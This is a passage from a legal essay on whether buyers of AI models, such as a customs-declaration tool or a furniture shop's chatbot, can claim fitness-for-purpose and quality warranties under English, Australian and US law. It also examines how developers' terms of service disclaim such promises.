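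The older case of Manchester Liners v Rea (1922) shows how the limit can work. As NWTF describes it, a merchant was liable for supplying coal that did not suit the buyer's steamer, because ships differ in the coal they need and coal merchants knew this. Finning had no comparable warning, since it was fitting a standard part to a standard type of engine and no one had told it of anything special about this engine.

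Hedley admits that the approach does not resolve one kind of case, where neither the goods nor the buyer's property is very unusual but the two still do not work together.

### When a developer supplies the model and a builder supplies the rest

Many businesses that pay for a general-purpose AI model are downstream builders, meaning they build their own products on another company's model. Suppose one of them sells freight companies a tool that reads shipping documents and fills in customs declarations. The builder writes the prompts (the instructions the model receives), supplies a table of tariff codes, and connects the model to the customs authority's filing system. The developer supplies only the model. Suppose again that a court applies the law of sale and that the contract excludes nothing.

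Some failures are clearly the builder's fault. If its tariff table is out of date, or its prompt tells the model to estimate a weight when the document omits one, the declarations will be wrong however good the model is. These are mistakes in the recipe, and on the reasoning in Ashington Piggeries, the builder relied only on itself for the recipe.

Suppose that the model often drops digits for all its users when it copies figures out of long documents. This resembles the contaminated herring meal. Someone who uses the model to summarise meetings may hardly notice, but a missing zero on a customs form can lead to a fine. The developer could not defend itself by showing that most of its customers were content, any more than Hill could by pointing to the healthy pigs and chickens. The builder would still have to show that the model dropped digits more often than a reasonably fit model would.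 Every model makes some errors, and Lord Wilberforce's point about wide purposes would help the developer, so a builder that needs almost perfect copying should say so before it buys.

The model might instead be sound in general but poor at customs work. For example, it might not reliably tell which of two tariff headings covers a bicycle with a small motor. If the builder chose the model without advice, this is like a food that is unsuitable only for mink, and the builder is supposed to know what customs work requires, just as the mink food buyer is supposed to know about mink. As with the accounting firm's expense forms, a recommendation from the developer's sales staff would change that conclusion. It might also change if the developer knew that builders were using the model this way and encouraged them. The majority in Ashington Piggeries would probably count that knowledge against the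 developer, but Lord Diplock would want to know what this builder had told the developer.

Even then the developer would probably not be responsible for every local rule. NWTF cites Teheran-Europe v Belton (1968), in which a Persian company bought machines in England that proved unsuitable for its home market. The buyer knew everything about that market and the seller knew nothing, so the court found no reliance on the seller's judgment. A builder that sells its customs tool in Peru is in a similar position if it knows Peruvian customs law and the developer does not.

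### Parts that do not work together

Responsibility for a failure is hardest to assign when the model and the builder's system each work well separately. In Jewson v Boyhan (2003), a man converting a building into flats bought boilers that, once installed, gave the flats a much lower energy rating than they had first received. Building Law Monthly's *Partial Reliance and Fitness for Purpose* reports that the seller was not liable, because the boilers were not substandard and the buyer was not entitled to rely on the seller for their energy efficiency in his flats. According to *Jewson Limited v Boyhan*, a digest of the decision, the buyer had the skill to assess what he was buying and relied on the seller only in part.

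Under this approach, the developer is responsible for the model's general abilities and the builder for how well the finished tool performs. That seems a sensible starting point, because the builder designs the tool and can test it before selling it, while the developer may never see it.

A developer that has become involved in the project is in a weaker position. In a 2011 case, a contractor, Makers, bought valves from BSS that were incompatible with the adaptors it was likely to use. BSS argued that Makers had not told it enough about the purpose. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and Building Law Monthly's *Parts Not Reasonably Fit for Their Purpose* explains that Makers had made the purpose known through its earlier orders for the same project. Similarly, a developer's engineers might have helped the builder connect an earlier version of the model to the filing system. If they then recommend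 a new version that writes dates in a format the system rejects, the developer can hardly say that it did not know what the builder needed.

Slater would protect the developer from some surprises. If one freight company's scanner added an invisible string of characters to every file, and the string made the model garble the weights, the loss would seem to stay with the builder if nobody knew about it, as the loss from the mysterious vibration stayed with the boat's owners. But courts should be slow to call such things peculiar. Finning was selling a part for one type of engine, whereas a developer that sells a model for use with almost any document knows that its customers' documents will be untidy in all sorts of ways, as the coal merchant knew that ships were different. Coping with that variety is a large part of what customers are paying for.

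Much would then depend on proof. The court in Slater never learned what caused the vibration, but it knew that the same design of camshaft worked in hundreds of other engines. A court could make a similar comparison by running the model on other builders' documents and running other models on this builder's documents. If the model failed only on this builder's documents, and other models failed on them too, the documents would be the likely cause. If other models handled them easily, the case would look more like Hedley's unresolved one, and the developer should probably lose, because the exception in Slater depends on a peculiarity that is plainly on the buyer's side.

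The developer would usually have the better evidence. Lord Weir relied heavily on an expert who worked for Caterpillar, and he remarked that examining the engine more closely before it was removed from the boat might have solved the mystery. A builder that does not record the model version, prompts and results may, like the boat's owners, struggle to show what caused a failure, particularly if the developer has since withdrawn that version.

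### The same model for every customer

A developer can also argue from *Hamilton v Papakura District Council and Watercare Services Ltd*, which the Privy Council decided in 2002. A New Zealand couple who grew cherry tomatoes in greenhouses claimed that traces of weedkiller in the town's water had damaged their plants, which were particularly sensitive to it. The council knew that local growers used its water, but it supplied the same water to more than 38,000 people, and the water was fit to drink. The majority held that the couple had not brought their special needs to the council's attention, and distinguished *Ashington Piggeries* because the council had only one supply of one product. The minority thought that a request for so much water for a horticultural business had made the purpose plain enough.

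Developers often sell the same model to many customers, so they could argue that no single builder should expect it to meet special needs. The argument has some force against a builder that signed up online and never spoke to anyone. But it is weaker than the council's argument, because the council had a statutory duty to supply water and no practical way to treat it further for particular growers. A developer can refuse a customer or offer a different model. It can also warn that the model is unsuitable for a particular use, as even the council did for a rose grower.

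A freight company that buys the builder's finished customs tool normally relies on the builder for all of it, including the model. The builder is then in Hill's position and may have to pay for its suppliers' faults. Hill recovered its loss from Norsildmel because the fault was in the meal. The builder can likewise recover from the model's supplier only when the fault is in the model, and it bears the cost of faults in its own prompts and data. If the freight company rewrites the prompts, it takes on Udall's role of supplying the recipe and can no longer blame the builder for faults in it.

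## A chatbot subscription: whether an AI model counts as goods

Groundnut meal, mink food and camshafts are plainly goods. A business that pays for an AI model usually receives nothing physical, so it may not get the promises that the law attaches to a sale of goods. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) describes a small business that pays a large supplier $1,000 a month for a chatbot to answer customers' questions around the clock. The chatbot misleads some of them. In the Treasury's view, the business is liable to its customers but may recover from the supplier if the malfunction breaches the statutory guarantee of fitness for purpose.

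### How the Australian claim works

If the business is a furniture shop, its chatbot might tell customers they can return a sofa within 60 days when the shop allows only 14. Australian law prohibits misleading conduct in trade even when the business acted honestly and reasonably, so the shop can't blame the software. Some respondents to the review worried that this rule would discourage small firms from adopting AI, because AI systems sometimes make things up. The Treasury answered that businesses must make sure their technology is fit for purpose, though it accepted that smaller firms would find this difficult.

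To claim against the supplier, the shop must first count as a consumer. The guarantees in the Australian Consumer Law cover business purchases that cost less than $100,000, with some exceptions. At $1,000 a month, the shop would take more than eight years to spend that much. Above the threshold, the guarantees still apply to things that people commonly buy for personal, domestic or household use. That might include an AI assistant that a large company buys if it's the kind people also pay for at home, but probably not specialised customer-service software, even if both run on the same model.

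The shop must then show that the chatbot was unfit. The guarantee covers any purpose the buyer told the supplier about before the purchase, and any purpose the supplier said the product would suit. A supplier that sells a support chatbot has presumably said it can support customers. But the law requires only reasonable fitness, so one wrong answer about sofas would hardly be enough to prove it unfit. The Treasury's example leaves open how often a support chatbot may be wrong before it becomes unfit.

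Proof is easier than it was for the owners of the fishing boat in Slater v Finning. According to the Australian Treasury, a buyer who wants an ordinary remedy such as a repair has to show only that the product malfunctioned, not what caused it. A buyer who goes to court for compensation must also prove that the malfunction caused the loss. The furniture shop needs compensation for its main loss, the sofas it had to take back, but its chat records should show which customers received the wrong answer.

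The shop's other remedies are less useful. After a major failure, it could cancel the contract and get back some of its money. After a minor one, the supplier could simply provide the service again, but the same model with the same settings will make the same errors. Some respondents doubted that this remedy made sense when the fault lay in the underlying algorithm.

### No reference point for quality

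Australian buyers of goods also get a guarantee of acceptable quality, which resembles the British requirement of satisfactory quality. The goods must be safe and free from defects, and must do everything that people commonly use them for. The Treasury admits that buyers of AI will find this hard to apply, because many early adopters "do not have a clear reference point" for judging quality. Few people could say what error rate is acceptable in a chatbot, although most have some idea how long a washing machine should last. The quality of the output may also depend on what the user types or says, and some products adapt to their users over time.

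The Treasury expects the uncertainty to shrink as buyers gain experience and courts decide cases. That may be optimistic for general-purpose AI models. Experience with a product establishes what buyers can expect from it when it stays much the same from year to year, but developers replace their models so often that experience with one is only a rough guide to the next.

A buyer with a particular purpose needs a general standard less. The furniture shop can check the chatbot's answers against its own returns policy without knowing anything about other chatbots. It still has to say how many mistakes are too many, but everyone can agree on what counts as a mistake.

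### Software as goods in Australia

Under the Australian Consumer Law, a product is either goods or a service. When a supplier provides both together, a court classifies the whole transaction as one or the other, and the buyer can't claim for both faulty goods and faulty services. The guarantee of acceptable quality applies only to goods, and the guarantee of due care and skill applies only to services. Fitness for purpose applies to both, so the furniture shop can make its claim without settling whether the chatbot is goods or a service.

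The statute lists computer software as goods. In ACCC v Valve (2016), a case about a company that sells computer games online, the Federal Court confirmed that this includes software delivered electronically. But the judge had to examine the parts of the product separately, and some, such as data that a computer does not execute, may not have been goods. The Australian Treasury thinks this kind of analysis is too difficult for many consumers and businesses.

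Most of an AI model consists of weights, the numbers a developer obtains by training it, and a separate program uses them to calculate each answer. A court that followed Valve closely might call the program software and the weights data, which would be odd because the weights are what the customer is paying for. The court could avoid that result by treating the two as a single product, and the Treasury expects AI to count as software. The furniture shop, however, receives neither the program nor the weights. It sends questions to someone else's computers and gets answers back, which looks much more like a service.

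Whether a product counts as goods also affects businesses further up the supply chain. A manufacturer of goods must reimburse a supplier who has compensated a consumer for a failure that was the manufacturer's fault. The manufacturer cannot contract out of this duty, though it can limit its liability for some commercial goods. If the manufacturer has no place of business in Australia, the importer has the duty instead. A downstream builder that sells a chatbot as a service has no such right to reimbursement from the model's developer, so it may have to rely on their contract.

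Some respondents wanted a new legal category for digital products. The Treasury found no evidence that the existing law was failing badly enough to justify one. Instead, it suggested adding digital products to the list of goods and rewording the definition of a manufacturer, which currently covers a person who "grows, extracts, produces, processes or assembles goods".

### Disks and downloads in England

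An English furniture shop would find it harder to claim for a bad chatbot. The Sale of Goods Act 1979 covers only goods, and under the corresponding statute for services, a supplier owes a business customer only reasonable care and skill. In Frost, a dairy was liable for its milk even though it had taken every precaution. But if a chatbot is a service and the contract contains no other promise about quality, a careful supplier could escape liability altogether.

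In the leading English case on software, St Albans council bought a computer system from International Computers Ltd (ICL) in the late 1980s to administer the community charge, or poll tax. An error in the software overstated the number of people liable to pay by nearly 3,000, so the council set the charge too low and lost a large sum. In 1996 the Court of Appeal held ICL liable for breaking an express obligation in the contract.

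One of the judges, Sir Iain Glidewell, also considered whether the software was goods. He thought that a program by itself was not goods but a disk carrying one was, and that a defective program made the disk defective. ICL's employee had loaded the program onto the council's computer and taken the disk away, so Glidewell concluded that the council had not bought any goods. But he said that even without a sale of goods, the common law would imply much the same promise, that the program would be reasonably capable of achieving its intended purpose.

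This is probably the English furniture shop's best argument. If a customer who never kept the disk could have a promise of fitness, a customer who uses a program over the internet can fairly ask for one too. But the court did not need Glidewell's remarks to decide the case, and they give the shop less than the statute would. Courts imply such a term only if the contract requires it, and they will not imply one that contradicts its express terms. If the supplier's terms promise only care, the court has a reason not to imply a promise of fitness as well.

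The distinction between software on a disk and downloaded software has become harder to defend. In Computer Associates v Software Incubator, a company ended its agreement with an agent who had promoted its software, and the agent claimed compensation under rules that applied only to sales of goods. The Court of Appeal held in 2018 that software delivered electronically was not goods. The UK Supreme Court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which decided in 2021 that supplying software electronically for a fee, with a perpetual licence, could be a sale of goods. The EU court was interpreting a directive on agents, so its decision doesn't settle the meaning of the 1979 Act. It also relied on the customer's right to keep and use a copy indefinitely, which a monthly subscriber to a chatbot does not have.

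### Digital content

Parliament avoided much of this difficulty for consumers by creating a third category, digital content, in the Consumer Rights Act 2015. The Act defines digital content as data that a business produces and supplies in digital form. If a consumer pays for it, it must be of satisfactory quality, fit for any particular purpose the consumer has made known, and as described. The definition seems wide enough to include a paid chatbot's answers, although a supplier might argue that it sells a service that happens to produce text. The furniture shop can't use this Act because it is buying for its business.

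EU law takes a similar position. Its directives give consumers rights over both digital content and digital services, so someone who subscribes to a chatbot doesn't have to prove that it counts as goods. The Australian Treasury notes that these protections don't cover sales between businesses unless the law says so. A freelance translator or a furniture shop may therefore have fewer rights over an AI model than a hobbyist who uses the same one.

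### The UK taskforce's view of AI

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges, lawyers and academics, published a legal statement on liability for unintended harm caused by AI. The statement does not bind courts, but it is likely to influence them because few cases have reached judgment. It describes contract as "the primary basis" for allocating liability between businesses in an AI supply chain, and finds that AI poses "no special difficulty" for contract law (quoted in Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

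According to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the taskforce points out that parties are free to divide risk and set performance standards as they wish. That freedom is useful to a bank that negotiates with a developer for six months, but not to a furniture shop that accepts standard terms by ticking a box. If those terms don't say how well the chatbot must perform, the shop needs an implied promise, which again raises the uncertainty over whether an AI model counts as goods.

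The taskforce did consider whether software is goods under a different statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products regardless of fault. Mills & Reeve report the taskforce's view that pure software and AI supplied as a service, including most chatbots, will fall outside that Act because they are unlikely to be goods. An AI system inside a robot would be covered. If the Act does not apply and nobody was careless, the statement says "the risk of harm lies where it falls", meaning that the person harmed bears the loss.

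"Goods" could have a different meaning in the 1979 Act, but a court would need a good reason to give it one, and Glidewell's reasoning supports the same conclusion as the taskforce's. There is some pressure for change. Robolawyer (2026), a legal-technology firm's blog, reports that the panel at a January 2026 consultation event mentioned a judge who thought it should make no difference whether software came on a CD or from the cloud. The panel still regarded strict liability for intangible products as a matter for Parliament. Osborne Clarke's *UK product liability* (2026) explains that the Law Commission is now reviewing the 1987 Act to see whether it deals adequately with AI and digital products.

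The statement also treats a model's generality as a reason for less liability. The taskforce says a developer is unlikely to be liable for a criminal's misuse of its system unless the system was obviously dangerous or the developer failed to prevent misuse when it should have. It adds, in a passage quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, that the more general the AI's purpose, "the more extreme the circumstances would have to be". Burges Salmon say the developer of a general-purpose model will usually not be liable in negligence for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested.

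This reasoning belongs to negligence, where liability depends on what a careful developer would have foreseen, and it should not be applied to fitness for purpose. In Ashington Piggeries, the breadth of the purpose lowered the standard the goods had to meet, but it also made the supplier liable for harm to animals the buyer had never mentioned. Once a customer has told the developer what it wants the model to do, and the developer has recommended the model for that job, the number of other jobs the model can do no longer matters.

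### The American test for mixed transactions

The American sales warranties are in Article 2 of the UCC, which applies to transactions in goods and defines goods as movable things. *Commercial Law as a Source of Privacy and Cybersecurity Protection* (Elvy, 2023) explains that when a transaction combines goods with something else, such as software or services, most courts ask which part predominates. If the buyer mainly wanted the goods, Article 2 and its warranties apply. Courts look at the wording of the contract, the parties' reasons for making it, the relative cost of the goods and the services, and the nature of the seller's business. No single factor is decisive, so a buyer may not know which law applies until a judge rules.

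American courts have often treated software as goods when the customer received a copy, as a federal appeals court did in Advent Systems v Unisys in 1991. The case for treating a chatbot subscription as goods is weaker, because the furniture shop receives nothing movable and a sale under Article 2 requires title to pass from seller to buyer for a price. Fortnow and Kim point out in *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services* that if a court treats an AI product as a service, or as licensed and not sold, the provider's terms are likely to govern. The shop could ask the court to apply Article 2 by analogy, as some courts have done for other transactions that were not sales, but the court would not have to agree.

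In 2022, the bodies responsible for the UCC approved amendments on mixed transactions, which take effect in each state that enacts them. If the sale of goods predominates, Article 2 applies to the transaction, though other law can still govern the parts that are not goods. If the sale of goods does not predominate, the Article 2 rules that mainly concern the goods still apply to the goods. This helps someone who buys a cheap gadget with an expensive subscription, because the gadget no longer loses its warranties when the subscription predominates. The amendments don't help the furniture shop, because a mixed transaction must include a sale of some goods and the shop has bought none.

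### The same model on a drive, online and in a toy

A developer can supply one model in several ways, and the buyer's rights may change each time although the model's mistakes do not.

The case for calling a model goods is strongest when a buyer, such as a hospital, pays for a permanent licence to run it on its own computers. The hospital then has its own copy, which it can keep using after the developer stops supporting it. If the weights arrive on a hard drive, then under Glidewell's reasoning the drive is goods, and a faulty model makes it defective. If the hospital downloads the same file, his reasoning leaves it with only the common-law promise, though the hospital would probably do better under Valve. Buyers would not expect the method of delivery to change the standard of quality they are owed. Many developers also publish weights free of charge, and someone who pays nothing for them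 has not bought them.

Most customers, like the furniture shop, instead use the model through a website or a programming interface. They hold no copy, and the supplier can change the model overnight. In England and the United States, a business that buys this kind of access is probably buying a service rather than goods. This is a little perverse, because the customers with the least control over the model and the least ability to inspect it also get the weakest implied promise.

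When a manufacturer builds the model into a device, the device is clearly goods. The Australian Treasury describes a vacuum cleaner that responds to spoken commands, fails to turn and damages the furniture. Its owner could claim under Australia's guarantee of acceptable quality without identifying the fault. Fortnow and Kim see a strong case for treating AI inside a toy or a car as part of the product, so that the product is defective if the AI fails. They were writing about product liability, but the same reasoning suits a warranty, since a buyer purchases a vacuum cleaner's wheels and the software that steers them together.

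The argument is less secure when the AI runs on a remote server. Elvy reports that in 2017, after a data breach involving VTech's toys with online features, a federal court in Illinois rejected a claim for breach of merchantability because it concerned "a defective service, not a good". A parent whose talking bear gives dangerous advice could meet the same objection if the bear sends each question to a model elsewhere and plays back the answer. The manufacturer would argue that the bear itself, including its speaker and microphone, had no defect.

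That distinction may suit a games console, which can still play games when an online service fails, but it is hard to accept for a bear that nobody would buy if it could not talk. Elvy notes that connected devices, unlike a roof or an ordinary household appliance, often need continuous services from the manufacturer to work. In such cases the service determines whether the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, and a court could enforce the warranty on the bear without treating the server as a movable thing.

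Price may lead courts to the opposite conclusion. A Peloton treadmill that cost about $4,000 came with a $39 monthly subscription, which would take more than eight years to cost as much as the machine. For a $100 bear with a $20 monthly subscription, it would take five months. Under the predominant-purpose test, a manufacturer could weaken its customers' warranties by charging less for the device and more for the service. The 2022 amendments reduce this danger because the device keeps its warranties even if the service predominates, but the parties could still dispute whether the device or the service failed.

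### Does AI that does not work breach both warranties?

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) examined 283 reported failures of AI and other data-driven systems from 2012 to 2021 and argued that existing law already deals with products that do not work. They wrote that "Defunct AI will breach both these warranties," meaning merchantability and fitness for a particular purpose. They assumed that the buyer had bought goods, which is doubtful for many of the systems people now use. Even if the buyer had, their own examples show that the claim is too broad.

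It works best for products that cannot do their only job. The paper mentions attempts to infer criminality from people's faces, which it describes as having no logical basis. If a company sold such a tool to a police force, the tool would be unfit for its ordinary purpose no matter who used it. If the force had relied on the company's expertise, it would also have a good claim for fitness for a particular purpose. A court that reasoned like the one in the photography printer case would reject this second claim, but the force would still win on the first.

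Amazon's facial recognition service, Rekognition, is a harder case. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used its default setting to compare photographs of members of Congress with a database of mugshots, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold to 95 or 99 per cent. Raji and colleagues found that Amazon's own blog posts and other marketing had used 80 or 85 per cent, and that at least one police customer did not know it had to change the setting. Amazon knew what police wanted the system for, so a police force that relied on its advice would have a strong fitness claim. Merchantability is less clear, because other customers might have used the lower setting for harmless jobs such as sorting holiday photos.

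In another of the paper's examples, the Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year. The paper counts this as a product failure if the designers could have prevented the misuse with instructions or warnings. A court applying the law of sale would ask what the seller had told the police and whether they had ignored it. If the seller had explained which photographs would work, neither warranty would help the police much.

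The claim is weakest for general-purpose AI models. A model can be useless for a customer's task and excellent for most others, so saying that it "does not work" leaves out the task. Like the accounting firm's expense forms, such a model could be merchantable under Kendall, and the customer would then have to rely on the fitness warranty. A furniture shop that picked a chatbot from a website after reading some reviews might have neither warranty, even if the chatbot answered questions about sofas very badly.

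Raji and colleagues are too pessimistic when they write that compensation for breach of warranty will be limited roughly to the value of the sale. The UCC also lets buyers recover consequential losses that the seller had reason to foresee and the buyer could not reasonably have prevented, unless the contract validly excludes them. These losses can be far larger than the price, as the repair costs were in the Irish case about crushed stone. If Article 2 covered its chatbot, an American furniture shop could claim for the sofas it had to take back as well as its $1,000 monthly subscription, although the supplier would argue that the shop could have prevented the loss by checking what the chatbot was telling customers.

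## What AI developers' terms of service disclaim and what survives

Even if a court agreed that the furniture shop's chatbot counted as goods and was unfit, the supplier would point to its terms of service. These almost always contain a disclaimer, a term that excludes or limits warranties.

Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the terms of six AI services from the position of an EU consumer. The services were Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT, and their contracts comprised 21 documents in November 2025. Two annotators read each service's terms and answered 59 questions about them, such as whether the provider gave any assurance of quality. In 57 cases only one annotator recorded a piece of information, and in 29 the two recorded different things. They settled these differences with a colleague who was used to reading legal terms.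 If careful readers differed 86 times, an ordinary customer has little chance of understanding the documents.

Pandit and colleagues assessed the terms of six providers. All six disclaimed warranties and reserved the right to change the service without notice, and none described the quality of its service or gave any assurance about it. Paying customers got the same terms as free users. The providers listed forbidden uses but never said which uses the service was designed for, so the contract contains no stated purpose that a buyer could judge the service against. The study did not assess advertising or model reports, where developers do describe what their models can do.

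At least one provider gives Europeans more favourable terms than these findings suggest. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI commits to "reasonable skill and care", acknowledges consumers' statutory rights and does not use the phrase "as is".

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, reviewed the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI in *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023). All five developers disclaimed warranties and refused liability for most kinds of loss. According to the review's text, all five also capped their liability at $200 or the price paid, but its table shows a cap for only four. The institute was responding to a proposal that the EU regulate only the businesses at the end of the supply chain, on the theory that these businesses would demand guarantees from developers. It found that developers gave them no enforceable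 assurances, and thought small firms probably lacked the power to demand any.

### A consumer contract and a business contract

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individuals outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. OpenAI supplies ChatGPT "as is" and explicitly disclaims merchantability, fitness for a particular purpose and satisfactory quality. Users agree to check that the output is accurate and suits their needs. OpenAI accepts no liability for lost profits or other indirect losses, and caps its liability for everything else at the greater of $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous 12 months. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240. OpenAI's promises to users are mostly administrative, such as 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that seriously disadvantage them and a refund of unused prepayments if it discontinues the service.

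Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that use its Claude models or build products on them. Anthropic warrants that it has authority to enter the contract and that doing so will not break its corporate rules, but it promises nothing about how well Claude works. The customer must warn its users to check factual statements before relying on them. The terms limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and neither side can claim lost revenue or the cost of a substitute.

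Suppose the builder of the customs tool paid Anthropic $60,000 last year, and its customers then incurred $2 million in fines because of dropped zeros. The builder could recover $60,000 at most. It would probably get less, because the fines look like consequential losses, which the contract excludes.

Anthropic does accept one large risk. If someone claims that a customer's authorised, paid use of Claude infringes intellectual property rights, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay any judgment, with some exceptions, and its liability cap does not apply. In 2023, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic required builders to cover the company against essentially any claim related to their access, even if they had kept to the terms. Developers can evidently change their terms substantially, presumably when enough large customers ask, but Anthropic has made no similar change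 on quality.

OpenAI promises more to its business customers. In its May 2025 services agreement, it warrants that its services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation", which includes any documentation it publishes. The "as is" clause is expressly subject to this warranty. A newer version of the agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI kept the warranty in the version for federal agencies that the US government approved in April 2026. The warranty's value depends on what counts as documentation. A page stating the maximum length of document the model can read surely counts, but a model report full of test scores is more debatable. The services agreement, too, normally caps OpenAI's liability at 12 months' payments.

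### What an American disclaimer can exclude

Section 2-316 of the UCC lets sellers exclude the implied warranties if they use the right words and make them easy to see. *Don't Be Inconspicuous*, a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner, explains that a written contract must mention merchantability or use a phrase such as "as is" or "with all faults". The clause must also be one that a reasonable person should have noticed. Some courts require larger or different type or a different colour, while others accept bold, italics or indentation. Courts also disagree about whether the buyer's experience matters. To exclude the fitness warranty, the seller needs a conspicuous written clause but does not have to name the warranty.

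OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms disclaim the implied warranties of merchantability and fitness for a particular purpose by name and in capitals, so a buyer is unlikely to defeat the disclaimers by attacking their wording. If the subscription is a service rather than a good, the UCC may not imply these warranties at all.

Express warranties are much harder to disclaim. Under section 2-316, a court must try to read the promise and the disclaimer as consistent, and if it cannot reasonably do so, the disclaimer has no effect. The drafters wanted to protect buyers from unexpected clauses that take back what the seller promised. If a developer states in its order form that the model can read 500-page files, it cannot cancel that promise with a clause excluding "all warranties, express or implied".

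The protection has a large gap, however. When the parties adopt a written contract as the complete statement of their agreement, the UCC's parol evidence rule generally stops either of them from adding to it with earlier statements. Both companies include a clause saying that their contract is complete, and Anthropic's describes the terms as the parties' "entire understanding" about the services. Suppose a salesperson emails the builder that the model copies figures with 99.9 per cent accuracy, and the builder then accepts the standard terms. The email might well have created an express warranty, but the builder probably cannot use it to prove one. The builder would have been safer if the same sentence had appeared in the order form or, under OpenAI's business agreement, in the documentation.

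The rule can also work against sellers. Foley & Lardner warns them not to rely on earlier messages to show that they excluded the warranty of merchantability, because the exclusion has to be in the final contract.

Fraud is an exception. Both companies normally choose California law for their American customers, and in Riverisland (2013) the California Supreme Court allowed a party to prove fraud with earlier statements that contradicted the written contract. But the builder would have to show that the salesperson was dishonest, which is much harder than showing that the figure was wrong.

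A buyer who proves an express warranty is still subject to the contract's liability cap. American courts usually enforce these caps between businesses unless they find them unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair, so even when a promise survives the disclaimer, the buyer may recover no more than a year's fees.

### Rights that buyers cannot sign away

The federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act of 1975 gives consumers some help. A company that gives a written warranty on a consumer product cannot disclaim the implied warranties, although it can limit them to the length of a reasonable written warranty. If the maker of the talking bear guarantees it in writing for a year, the parents keep the warranty of merchantability for at least that year. But the Act covers only tangible products, which probably excludes a chatbot subscription. It also does not require a written warranty, so a company that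 gives none can still sell "as is" unless state law prevents it. Massachusetts, for example, does not enforce disclaimers of implied warranties on consumer goods.

In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets a seller exclude the implied terms about quality and fitness in a sale to another business only if the exclusion is reasonable. A supplier using its own standard terms must also show that any other limits on its liability for breach are reasonable. Courts consider factors such as the parties' bargaining strength, whether the customer could have bought elsewhere without the clause, and whether the supplier could have insured itself. ICL, which supplied St Albans council with its faulty poll tax software, had capped its liability at £100,000. The court found the cap unreasonable, partly because ICL had insurance of £50 million. A large AI developer might also struggle to show that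 a $100 cap is reasonable.

But developers may be able to avoid the Act by choosing another country's law. OpenAI applies California law when Europeans use its consumer service for business, and Anthropic applies Irish law to its British customers. The Act overrides a choice of foreign law that a supplier imposed mainly to evade it, but a Californian company has an obvious legitimate reason for choosing California law. Irish law has its own test of fairness and reasonableness for business sales of goods, so Anthropic's British customers may lose less protection.

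When British consumers pay for digital content, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 attaches promises about quality, fitness and description that the business cannot exclude, however reasonable the exclusion. If a chatbot counts purely as a service, the consumer keeps at least the promise of reasonable care and skill. Free digital content usually carries no promise of quality.

The EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services also protects many consumers who provide personal data instead of money. That could cover free chatbots, since Pandit and colleagues found that five of the six providers trained on conversations unless users opted out. The service must be fit for the purposes people normally use such services for, and the supplier's public statements count towards what a consumer can reasonably expect. A supplier can depart from that standard only if it tells the consumer about the specific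 shortcoming and the consumer separately accepts it. A general warning that output "may not always be accurate" is unlikely to be enough. Pandit and colleagues add that disclaimers may be unfair under an older directive, and they consider it plainly unfair for DeepSeek to subject EU consumers to Chinese law alone.

In Australia, a disclaimer can itself break the law. Valve, the online games seller, told customers that they had no right to refunds. The Federal Court held that this misled them about their statutory guarantees, and fined the company A$3 million. The guarantees applied even though Valve had chosen the law of Washington State. The furniture shop would also keep its guarantee of fitness. But if the product is not of a kind that people ordinarily buy for personal or household use, the supplier can limit the remedy to supplying the service again or paying to have it supplied again.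 The shop could then recover the cost of the sofas only by showing that the supplier's reliance on this limit was unfair or unreasonable.

### Should developers be allowed to disclaim?

Developers have a reasonable case for disclaiming liability. A customer can use the same model, at the same price, to write a birthday poem or to check a $50 million contract, and only the customer knows how much is at stake. If the developer had to pay for every failed contract, it would charge everyone more, so people who write poems would in effect be insuring people who check contracts.

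This is a good reason to limit damages, but it does not justify refusing to promise any level of quality. A developer could keep its cap on damages and still promise that the model will do what its documentation describes, as OpenAI does for businesses. The fitness warranty also does not make a developer responsible for every use its customers think of. The disclaimer matters most to a customer who explained the job and followed the developer's advice, and that customer has the strongest claim to some protection.

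Low prices are also a weak justification for disclaimers, because price already helps to set the required quality. Someone who buys a cheap subscription can expect only modest quality, even without a disclaimer. A company spending millions of dollars a year on a model can fairly expect more than someone on a free plan, yet Anthropic's standard terms apply the same disclaimer to its largest and smallest customers.

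Pandit and colleagues are too quick to conclude that either the services are not good enough or the providers are avoiding responsibility. A developer might be quite sure that its model copies figures correctly in most documents and still not know how it will handle one customer's faded invoices. Disclosing that uncertainty would help buyers more than disclaiming everything, and in Britain a specific warning about faded invoices would protect the developer too.

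The case for disclaimers is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights free of charge. The developer may never learn who is using the model and cannot correct copies people have already downloaded. Since nobody has bought anything, the law of sale implies no promise. The EU directive also generally excludes free open-source software when the supplier takes no payment and uses personal data, if at all, only for purposes such as improving the software's security. Holding these developers to a warranty would probably lead many to stop publishing weights.

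But somebody often charges for a free model later, by hosting it or building it into a product. The Apache 2.0 licence, which Mistral and others have used for their models, disclaims the original developer's warranties but allows anyone who redistributes the work to sell their own warranty. The law could likewise hold the company that charges the customer responsible for a model it did not make, as Hill was responsible for the herring meal. Hill could pass the loss back to its supplier, but this company could not recover its loss from a developer that gave the model away, so it would have to test the model first or charge enough to cover the risk.

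The table assumes that the buyer accepts standard terms with an "as is" clause.

| Buyer | Promise the buyer keeps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US business with an online subscription | Express promises in the written contract | Liability cap; earlier statements usually excluded |
| US consumer buying a device with a written warranty | Implied warranties | Seller may limit how long they last |
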